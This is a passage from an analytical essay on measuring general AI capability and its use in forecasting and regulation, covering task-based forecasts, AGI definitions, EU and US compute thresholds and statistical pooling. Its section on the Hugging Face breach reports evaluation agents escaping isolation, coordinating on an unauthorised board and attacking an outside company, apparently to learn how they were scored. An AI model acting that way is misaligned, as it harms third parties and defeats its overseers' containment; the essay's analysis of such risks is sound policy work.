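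### A forecast built from occupational tasks

The bounded alternative looks strongest in the work of Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, who forecast AI performance on a stated range of tasks without using a general index.

The researchers started with 18,786 task statements from O\*NET and had GPT-4 pick out those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task. They collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and limited each answer to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without changes.

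The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient and 27% were better than an average worker's. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study included only work that a language model could help with. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

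Mertens and colleagues contrast a "crashing wave", in which AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length, with a "rising tide", in which it improves on short and long tasks together. They found a rising tide, with AI's success rate falling by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. That slope is about a quarter as steep as the one they estimated from METR's data.

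A doubling time is misleading here because the slope is so flat that doubling a task's length makes little difference to success. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every four months in METR's data. Yet by the published slopes, the odds of success grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, compared with about 6 on METR's software tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report changes in the success rate.

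If the trend continues, they expect the best models to complete most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and to do better work than an average employee 78% to 91% of the time. They regard these forecasts as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

News reports often give an earlier forecast. The spring version, which Krass describes in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, used more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings and predicted success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) and ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) both carried that range in April. Mertens and colleagues replaced it with the 2030 forecast as their headline result in the revision of 21 July. The old range is still compatible with the new data. At the pace in the July version, success would run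 from about 81% on the longest tasks at the start of 2029 to about 94% on the shortest at the end of the year. But the 2030 forecast is the better one to use because it rests on more than three times as many ratings.

This is a good forecast for anyone interested in text-based work, and it is clear exactly which tasks it covers. But in Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns that a success rate isn't the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today, partly because real workers have to find the information that the study supplied. Each answer also received only about one rating, while GDPval's graders gave nine verdicts per task. If raters wrongly reject one good answer in ten, even a perfect system will score 90%, and an extrapolation to 97% can't account for such errors.

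A bigger weakness is that the ratings are slow to collect. They took from September 2025 to July 2026, and the newest model in the study dates from August 2025. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in about the time since then. Ho and colleagues can refit their index in seconds once new scores come in, but they depend on others to run the benchmarks.

### Whether broad gains are evidence of a general quantity

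A general capability that improved over time would produce gains across many kinds of work, and Mertens and colleagues found such gains. Newer leading models beat older ones by about the same amount, in log-odds, on short and long tasks, and the improvement was similar in most of the 22 job families. A forecaster who had seen the gains in half of the families could have made a decent guess about the rest, which supports using a general quantity for prediction.

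The gains across tasks do not show that one ability lies behind them, because developers could have improved many separate abilities at once, as in Epoch's contingent world. Averages for old and new models also can't show whether, among models of the same age, those better at sales tasks are better at nursing tasks too. And since every task required a short written answer, a single skill, such as writing plausible professional prose, could have raised the ratings on all of them.

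Success clearly fell as tasks got longer in half of the families, most steeply in personal care and service, but had no statistically significant relationship with task length in the other half. So even within text-based work, a time horizon measured in one field is a poor guide to another.

Using this study to argue that nobody needs a general measure is somewhat ironic, because an average over thousands of tasks from nearly every part of the economy is itself fairly general. Its advantage over Epoch's index is that it starts from a list of tasks, so it can be read as describing a definite body of work.

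### Noticing a change of pace

Some researchers expect AI progress to accelerate as AI systems speed up AI research. A forecaster would want to know quickly if this had begun. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which the rate of improvement suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. If the chance of an acceleration was 10% beforehand, and the method never missed a real one, an alarm would increase that chance to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

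When applied to real data, the method detected the index's acceleration in April 2024, which was just short of the twofold change it was meant to find. METR's horizons also seemed to accelerate that year, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since the changing mix of tests that he suspects caused one acceleration could explain both.

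Whether the trend accelerates depends on the choice of axis. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale but an ever-steeper curve in hours. Lewis points out that if hours were the right unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it. A domain measure can sometimes avoid this problem because the decision determines the unit. For the document firm, a rise from 90% to 95% is worth 4 dollars per document, the same as a rise from 95% to 100%.

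AISI's domain series on cyber attacks tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete. AISI first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 reported that new models had exceeded the faster trend. Anyone who had planned a year of security work around the first estimate would have prepared for tasks to become 2.8 times as long, while the second estimate implies 5.9 times.

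The series was still useful. The advice and the government warning that followed AISI's tests didn't depend on any opinion about AI in general. The change also might not have shown up in a general index. If the pace doubles in one of ten equally weighted domains, the average pace rises by only 10%, far too little for Ho and colleagues' method to detect.

The cyber series lacked an outside check. In July 2025, METR had put doubling times in software and reasoning at two to six months, so eight months for cyber tasks should have looked slow. A forecaster could have given some weight to those results, as a sensible employer does with outside evidence when its own local study is small. Averaging the growth rates for doubling times of eight and four months gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, which is much closer to AISI's revised figure. This is one example chosen with hindsight, and Tesla's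 self-driving system shows how wrong the same reasoning could go. The reasoning works only for domains that tend to improve together, and studies of a general factor try to find out whether they do.

### Definitions of AGI

Many forecasters want to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, so they have to decide what would count as AGI. They could name a score on Epoch's index, but no score marks a natural boundary. Three well-known groups have instead built definitions from bounded parts.

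The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, counts AI as AGI only if it is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

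The word "every" makes that forecast depend on how abilities are related. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and in a given year AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI meets the standard in all 300 is about 5%. If success in one guarantees success in the others, the chance is 99%. A forecaster could know the probability for each occupation and still not know the probability for all of them. Anyone using the definition needs a view on how far a general factor extends, even though the definition doesn't mention general capability.

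Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines specific tests into questions about general AI. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on school-leavers' mathematics and learn an old Atari game. A harder question, on the "first general AI system", adds tasks such as assembling a model car. In July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the harder question.

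Specific tests make it easier to agree whether a prediction has come true. But AI soon passes the easiest tests in the bundle, and the date then depends on the one it still fails or that nobody has run yet. A system doesn't learn to play the Atari game by solving FrontierMath Tier 4. The forecasts therefore predict when AI will pass every test in one particular bundle, although somebody could reasonably have called many other bundles general.

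The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. This is a bounded domain with an obvious connection to a decision, since a company that automates its coding may make faster progress in AI research. METR's software tasks are also close to this work. But the milestone has little direct bearing on law or nursing, and forecasting progress in other occupations from it requires evidence that progress in coding carries over.

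Definitions like these give forecasters something definite to predict, which Epoch's index doesn't. They are much less helpful for tracking progress, because each is either met or not. The Forecasting Research Institute could reduce this problem by regularly publishing the share of occupations in which AI already meets its standard. After a few years, that record would also show whether AI tends to meet the standard in many occupations together or in one at a time.

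## What governance loses without a general measure

A forecaster who can't define general AI can predict a specific milestone instead, but a law on general AI systems has to state which systems it covers, and companies will argue over the wording. Governments might want a general measure of capability to decide which models a law covers, choose which of those models should undergo expensive tests, catch dangers that nobody has listed, and compare developers over time. The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to legislate without one, because its definitions refer to general capability even though there was no agreed way to measure it.

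### Generality in the AI Act

The Act places duties on companies that release "general-purpose AI models" in the EU, meaning models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". These companies must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

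None of these phrases refers to a particular task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that it is "not feasible" to list the tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose, which is close to the first premise of the finite-test-set argument. The Commission instead uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can produce language, or turn text into images or video. For systemic risk, the threshold is in the Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has the original rule that the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 operations.

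For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission justifies the lower threshold with eight unnamed models of around a billion parameters. The largest, with 3.8 billion, took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train and falls below the threshold, while the smallest, with 600 million, took 1.3 × 10^23 and falls above it because its developer used eleven times as much data. The Commission doesn't report how many tasks either model can do, so the comparison can't show whether the threshold separates general models from narrow ones. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold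 at 10^22. The Commission explains that it raised the figure after dropping examples that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research. This was a decision about whom the law should cover, made without new evidence about generality.

The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it displays significant generality. Compute therefore stands in for generality, which the law names without explaining how to measure it. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality". Checking whether compute is a strong predictor would require a measure of generality to compare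 it with.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first few, which are the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. Others concern the number of users and benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training. Counting tasks requires a rule for telling them apart, since summarising leases and summarising newsletters could be one task or two. Users are easier to count, but their number measures reach rather than capability. A mediocre model that 50 million people rely on could do more damage than an excellent one with a thousand users, so even a perfect capability measure would not be enough to determine which models pose systemic risks.

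### The case for counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the usual reasons for using training compute in place of a general measure. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, outsiders can verify it, and a developer knows it early. The paper recommends it only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

Early notice matters a great deal to a regulator. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. Because developers plan training runs in advance, this duty can arise before training starts, when there is no model to test. The model's score on a general index could be forecast at that point, but the developer would have to do it, using compute as one of the main inputs.

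Developers also can't easily understate compute by making a model perform badly. If a law imposed expensive duties on every model that scored above 150 on an index, a developer could save money by prompting its model carelessly during the tests, but to reduce training compute it would have to give up some of the training. Using compute also helps small companies, which can calculate it by multiplying two numbers more easily than they can commission evaluations. One reply to the Commission's consultation, filed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, calls capability evaluations the best metric but accepts that compute could provide legal certainty in the near term.

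Earlier results give a rough idea of how much a regulator loses by relying on such a proxy. In Zhu's test, release date and model size accounted for 46% of the variation in scores on a hidden benchmark, while an average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%. Suppose the Commission wants to find the tenth of models that are best at some hazardous skill, but can test only a fifth of all models. If scores follow bell curves and the skill is as predictable as Zhu's benchmarks, choosing which models to test by size and date would find about 67% of those models, choosing by average score would find about 88%, and choosing at random would find 20%.

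These percentages are only illustrative, because compute isn't the same as size and date, and Zhu's hidden benchmarks tested ordinary work. They suggest that a general score would filter existing models better than compute would, but that neither is safe as the only filter, because both would let some dangerous models through untested.

The Act does use capability scores at a later stage. Exceeding the compute threshold starts the process, but a provider can end it by proving that its model isn't among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, the provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them, as evidence of general capability. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission counts those as ways of reducing a risk that the model still poses.

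*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that under these rules the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026) reports that the Commission asked companies in late August about their safety and security measures, and by October was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them. The requests do not mean that the companies broke the law.

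### What the operation count misses

The number is less exact than it looks. The guidelines allow estimates accurate to within 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines must also define which operations count. A developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computing used for all 100. But when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), the operations that trained the large model don't count. A small model could therefore gain some of the abilities of a model trained with far more than 10^25 operations while staying below that threshold itself.

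Better training methods cause a different problem, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that compute halves every eight months, a developer who needed 10^25 operations when the Act came into force in August 2024 would need only 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. If the law is meant to catch models above some fixed level of danger, its threshold should have fallen by a factor of eight over the same period.

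The Commission says that high-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models of the day and do not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities". On that reading, the threshold should rise as developers build larger models, which would lift the duties on older models even though they are as capable as ever. A model that could help with a serious attack in 2025 could still do so after a better one came out in 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and whichever way it does so, it will be choosing between regulating the most advanced models and regulating a level of danger. A general index could only inform that choice.

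The count also leaves out most of the computing that happens when people use a model, because Recital 111 covers operations used to improve the model "prior to deployment". Many current systems do better on hard problems when they have more time to work, as AISI saw on its simulated networks. Two users of the same model can therefore get quite different capabilities from it, depending on how much computing they are willing to pay for.

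Adding the computing a model does in use to its training total wouldn't help much. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes ten million tokens while working on one problem uses about 2 × 10^18 operations, or one five-millionth of the threshold. Adding up everybody's use would give a much larger number, but it would mainly measure how popular the model is. A regulator who cares about computing in use has to test the model and state how much computing it was allowed, instead of just counting operations.

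### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California and New York also use compute, but combine it with a revenue test, which is unrelated to capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of "foundation models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", so here too an operation count makes a vague idea of generality enforceable. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopted the same two figures when the state amended it. The version that the legislature first passed used a test based on developers' spending on computing.

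| Law | Test | What the test stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, plus language, image or video output | Significant generality |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | High-impact capabilities |
| California, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Being near the frontier |
| California and New York, large developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Ability to bear the cost, and perhaps reach |

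A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's heaviest duties but fall outside both state laws. The states' higher threshold is easier to defend as a way to supervise a handful of leading companies than as a way to catch every model above a certain level of danger.

Revenue is simple to check, and using it spares start-ups from expensive paperwork. But it only measures last year's sales. A company that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing could train the world's most capable model without counting as a large developer. The compute test would still bring it under California's lighter rules, which include reporting serious safety incidents. Revenue works reasonably well for deciding who can afford to comply, provided another test identifies the models that matter.

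These laws show that a legislature can draw a boundary without measuring general capability, but it then has no assurance that the boundary falls where it intended. That seems tolerable for publishing duties and incident reports, since including a harmless model mainly creates unnecessary paperwork. It would be much less tolerable for a rule that banned models above the boundary or declared those below it safe.

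### General systems have no obvious test

Some legal scholars would rather not regulate at the level of the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) starts from how people test a system built for one purpose, such as predicting which borrowers will repay a loan. The developer trains the system on some past loans, and an evaluator checks its predictions for the rest against whether those borrowers repaid. Such a test has what Wang and colleagues call a self-evident target. It also has clear limits, because the system will only process loan applications. Another evaluator with the same data can reproduce the result.

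A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words, but hardly anyone uses it for that, so evaluators have to measure something else, often a broad ability such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that the connection between these scores and performance on real tasks is "often quite tenuous". Performance also depends on how people prompt the model, adapt it and fit it into their work. They criticise California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, because it would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, when much of that harm would depend on what happened after release.

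They conclude that regulators should mostly regulate uses and consequences. A law against discrimination in lending can apply to a loan decision whether a general model, a narrow model or a bank clerk made it. This is the practical reply applied to law, and it is convincing for lending. Once a bank uses a general model to assess loans, what to measure is self-evident again, and an evaluator can test the model on held-back loans as they would any other system.

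There is also good evidence that technical rules invite evasion. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one way of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered. An AI developer facing a limit on training compute has a similar incentive to look for methods that don't count toward the limit, such as distillation.

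Compute thresholds can also include too much and too little. Wang and colleagues worry that a threshold could include climate models, which need a lot of compute, and miss misinformation bots, which need little. The EU has dealt with the first problem fairly well, since the guidelines expressly exclude models that only simulate weather. The second is harder, because the provider of a small but surprisingly general model has no task list or compute figure to go by and must recognise for itself that the law applies.

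But Wang and colleagues make an exception for catastrophic harms. They would allow rules based on technical properties if ordinary regulation is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. A court can't compensate everyone after an engineered pandemic. For such harms, a government wants to know about dangerous models before anyone uses them, so it needs a way to decide which models to examine. Their argument removes most of the reasons for regulating general capability as such, but not the need to choose which models to examine.

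### Deciding which models are the most advanced

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a comparison with "the most advanced models", so the Commission needs some way to rank models. Domain tests can rank two models only when the same model does better on all of them. If one is better at biology and the other at hacking, which is more advanced depends on how much weight each subject gets.

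How often one model beats another on every test depends on the correlations between the tests. Suppose the Commission compares two models on tests in five domains. If the tests were unrelated, one model would win all five only about 6% of the time. This would rise to about 49% if each pair of tests had the correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks of different kinds. So a general factor makes "most advanced" a workable term for about half of all pairs. For the rest, the Commission would have to choose weights, as Epoch does when it decides which benchmarks go into its index.

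A regulator that follows developers over several years needs the ranking even more. It might want to know whether openly available models are catching up with the leading commercial ones, or whether a company's abilities are growing faster than its safety staff. Repeated hacking tests would answer the first question for hacking but give little warning about other subjects. An index would cover those subjects too, though its scale would be less certain.

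Most enforcement depends on measuring a single hazard. If the hacking scores of a developer's models have risen sharply, the Commission can act on that without asking whether the company is ahead overall. A general measure tracked over time is more useful for planning, such as deciding how many evaluators an agency should hire, and for judging when the 10^25 threshold is out of date.

### Persuasion

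People who want a general measure often worry about dangerous abilities that nobody has listed. Persuasion is a good test case for this worry because companies and governments have disagreed about whether to list it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its High and Critical labels. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including limits on using its products for political campaigning. Three months later, the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework that September.

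The Code is voluntary, but Arab 48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. So OpenAI has agreed to assess in Europe a risk close to the one it dropped from its own framework. Separately, the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the fines at up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies to what someone does with a system, the kind of rule Wang and colleagues prefer.

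In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A company tracking persuasion would want to know about this sort of result before releasing a system, even though it doesn't prove that anyone has manipulated an election and an honest argument can be very persuasive.

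The case is weaker evidence for the worry about unlisted hazards than it first appears, because OpenAI had listed persuasion and considered it before moving it elsewhere. If that was a mistake, it was about priorities, and a general score wouldn't have corrected it, since OpenAI already knew that its models were becoming more capable.

Suppose nobody had thought to test persuasion. General scores rose throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026, and if persuasion belongs to the common factor, that rise would still have been a reason to expect more persuasive models. But it couldn't have shown that models were about to overtake champion debaters, because nobody would have run the debates.

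Persuasion may also be less closely tied to general ability than mathematics is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study led by Hackenburg in 2025, found that training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that prompting could increase it by up to 27%. Larger models were also more persuasive, but size mattered less than training or prompting. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ considerably in persuasiveness, and a developer could make a model more persuasive without changing its score.

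So a general score would at most have prompted a wider search. That has some value, but nearly every leading model beats its predecessor, so an alarm triggered by any rise in the score would go off at nearly every release. Requiring developers to search widely before each major release would have the same effect without an index. The score would add information only if it jumped unexpectedly, and Ho and colleagues' method for detecting such changes often raised false alarms.

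A bounded inventory might also have guided the wider search better than a general score. One of O\*NET's 41 generalised work activities is selling to people or influencing them. An evaluator who considered how each activity on that list could be misused would have reached persuasion without special foresight. This wouldn't work for an ability that no human job uses.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a cyber evaluation. Cyber attacks had long been a widely listed AI risk, and OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February. This suggests that a longer list of risks or a better capability score would not be enough to prevent such incidents.

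Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

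The chance of such an incident can be split into three parts:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(containment fails).

A capability test estimates the middle term. Neither a cyber benchmark nor a general index measures the first term, which concerns what agents tend to do, or the third, which concerns how they are contained and monitored. In OpenAI's decoy tests, for example, the more capable of two models was less likely to attack.

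Rare behaviour also matters more when many agents are running. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack on its own, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would do so. An evaluator who watched a single agent 100 times would probably see nothing wrong. And if agents can recruit one another, as these apparently did, one agent's behaviour is a poor guide to the group's.

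Capability still mattered, because less skilled agents would have failed to break in. The cyber scores were also relevant to how much containment OpenAI needed, since a developer that knows its agents can break into real companies should contain them more securely. But the information was available and the containment failed anyway. Testing also created the opportunity for the break-in, because a cyber evaluation has agents attempt attacks. More domain tests of this kind would create more such opportunities unless developers also improve isolation.

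A general threshold can help less directly. Under the guidelines, a provider's duties for a model with systemic risk begin at the start of the main training run and continue through later development, testing and use. If the developer means to release the model in the EU, these duties therefore cover the months of evaluation before release. The operation count determines which developers must assess and reduce whatever risks their models pose, so nobody has to predict that agents will set up an unauthorised message board. This doesn't ensure that developers will do so competently, but a law that attached duties only to named capabilities would not have covered the message board at all.

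### Misleading numbers and revisable lists

A sceptic can reply that a general number does more harm than good in a regulator's hands, because its simplicity encourages officials to treat every model below a threshold as safe. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a dangerous virus while failing every test of language, mathematics and coding. It would score low on a general index, and training it might take far less than 10^25 operations. An agency that inspected only models with high general scores would miss it.

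This is a good objection to using a general number as the only filter, but not to using one to add models to the inspectors' list, since hazard-specific rules can cover the virus model separately. Wang and colleagues describe another safeguard: follow a harm through every step it requires and guard the steps that don't depend on AI. Somebody who has designed a virus still has to obtain materials and use a laboratory. Screening orders for those materials works against users of any model, including models regulators don't know about. It may work less well if AI makes it possible to use materials that nobody controls.

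The sceptic can add that lists can be updated. The Commission may update the criteria in Annex XIII, as myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4* records, and California's SB 53 calls for a yearly review of its definitions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act first banned eight practices. An amendment this summer has already added a ninth, covering systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. That ban takes effect in December 2026.

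By the time the EU added that entry, fake intimate images had already hurt many people. Wang and colleagues, writing before the amendment, described the harm as current and well documented. Revising a list after the first cases may be acceptable when harm builds up case by case, but not when the first case could kill millions of people. Such cases are the main reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on a list.

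A panel of experts might do that job instead of a general score. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the panel will help evaluate model risks and establish testing standards. Under Article 51, an alert from the panel can lead the Commission to designate a model that the compute threshold missed. The experts could react to a persuasion experiment, an odd incident or a rumour from a laboratory, none of which would change a general score. They would need enough time and enough access to the models to look for things that nobody had asked them about.

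## Using a general score and domain tests together

An evaluator who has a general score for a model and a few test results from the domain she cares about can combine them with a standard statistical method. AI researchers have also tried replacing the general score with a profile of scores, or using it only to decide which models need a closer look.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates a domain score as a weighted average of what the domain test found and what the general score predicts:

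estimate = w × (domain result) + (1 − w) × (general prediction), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of tasks in the domain test and σ is the standard deviation of the result on a single task, so σ²/n is the variance that chance adds to the average. The symbol τ is the standard deviation of true domain scores around the general predictions. If τ is small, the general score predicts domain scores well and gets most of the weight.

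Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and σ is 50, the maximum for tasks scored pass or fail. The general score predicts 70% success, but the system succeeds on only 40% of the domain tasks.

- After 10 tasks, w = 100/(100 + 250) ≈ 0.29, and the estimate is about 61%.
- After 400 tasks, w = 100/(100 + 6.25) ≈ 0.94, and the estimate is about 42%.

The general score matters most when a domain has had the least testing. It carries as much weight as σ²/τ² domain tasks, or 25 in this example. The document firm, with 400 marked summaries, would have gained almost nothing from it. A general prediction of 70% would have lowered the firm's 94% by about a third of a point.

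Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tried this on four small language models. They drew a small sample from sets of multiple-choice questions divided by topic and estimated each model's accuracy on each topic. The pooled estimates had on average 30% less squared error than the topic's own score, and 20% less than a prediction from other data. That prediction varied between models but was much the same across topics for any one model, so it worked rather like a general score. On one set with many questions per topic, however, the topics' own scores were slightly more accurate than the pooled estimates.

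How much a general score adds depends on what an evaluator would use without it. One baseline in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) is the average score of other systems, which uses no information about the system being tested. If models' success rates on a job have a standard deviation of 15 points, that average is still about as accurate as a test of 11 domain tasks. In Zhu's study of hidden benchmarks, predictions from other benchmarks would typically have missed by about 7 points on such a job, which is about as accurate as a test of 50 tasks. Compared with the average, then, the general score saves the evaluator about 40 tasks per domain. That saving might matter to an agency with 50 domains to cover, but it would make little difference to an employer with one.

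*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives outside evidence much less weight. Its method starts from public results on other evaluations but counts them as only two tasks. With a starting guess of 70% and four successes in ten tasks, it would give an estimate of 45% instead of 61%. The paper reports that the method cut a measure of squared prediction error by about a quarter compared with always predicting 50%.

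### When nobody knows τ

An evaluator can estimate the formula's τ only from domains that have both a general prediction and plenty of test results. With few such domains, the estimate is very rough. If the true scores in four domains varied around the predictions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 6 to 37 points. Depending on which value in that interval the evaluator used, the pooled estimate in the example could be anywhere from about 45% to 67% after ten tasks in a fifth domain. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) doesn't need to estimate how domains in general vary, because its analysis of MMLU treats the exam's four broad domains as fixed.

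The problem is worse for a domain unlike any tested, because results from the four known domains may not help predict performance in it. The evaluator may also have no general prediction to start from, because each curve that Epoch AI uses to convert its index into expected scores on a benchmark requires existing scores on that benchmark. An evaluator who took a prediction of 70% and a τ of 10 from ordinary office work would get an answer that looked precise but had no basis.

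Pooling also lowers the average error across many domains but raises it in unusual ones. If the true success rate in the example is 40%, the estimate after ten tasks will typically miss by about 22 points, compared with 16 for the plain test score. An employer with a pass mark of 60% would then probably deploy a system that fails most of the time. Where such a mistake would be serious, I think it is better to assume a large τ and run more tasks.

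Partial pooling uses a general score only as a predictor. A critic who denies that a general capability exists could therefore accept the method, because the dispute would then be about the size of τ. If success in one domain is unrelated to success in others, as she claims, the general score will predict no better than the average of other systems, and estimating τ from enough domains will show this.

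### ADeLe's scales of task demands

Another approach is to describe what a task requires and predict a system's performance from that. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, do this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They rate each test question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and modelling other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. They rate time separately because a question with ten easy sums is harder to get right than a question with one, although it needs no more mathematics.

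GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written rules with example questions for each level. Five people rated a sample, and the model's ratings agreed with their consensus about as well as the people agreed with one another.

To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They plot the success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the system succeeds half the time. The preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) applies this method to Llama-3.1-405B on natural science. After filtering, 3,785 questions remained. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because the success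 rate at each level would stay the same.

A profile of such abilities can explain scores that look contradictory. One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems and 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems. Its reasoning abilities were between levels 4 and 5. A typical school problem required levels of 2 or less, while the olympiad problems required about 4 and sometimes 5.

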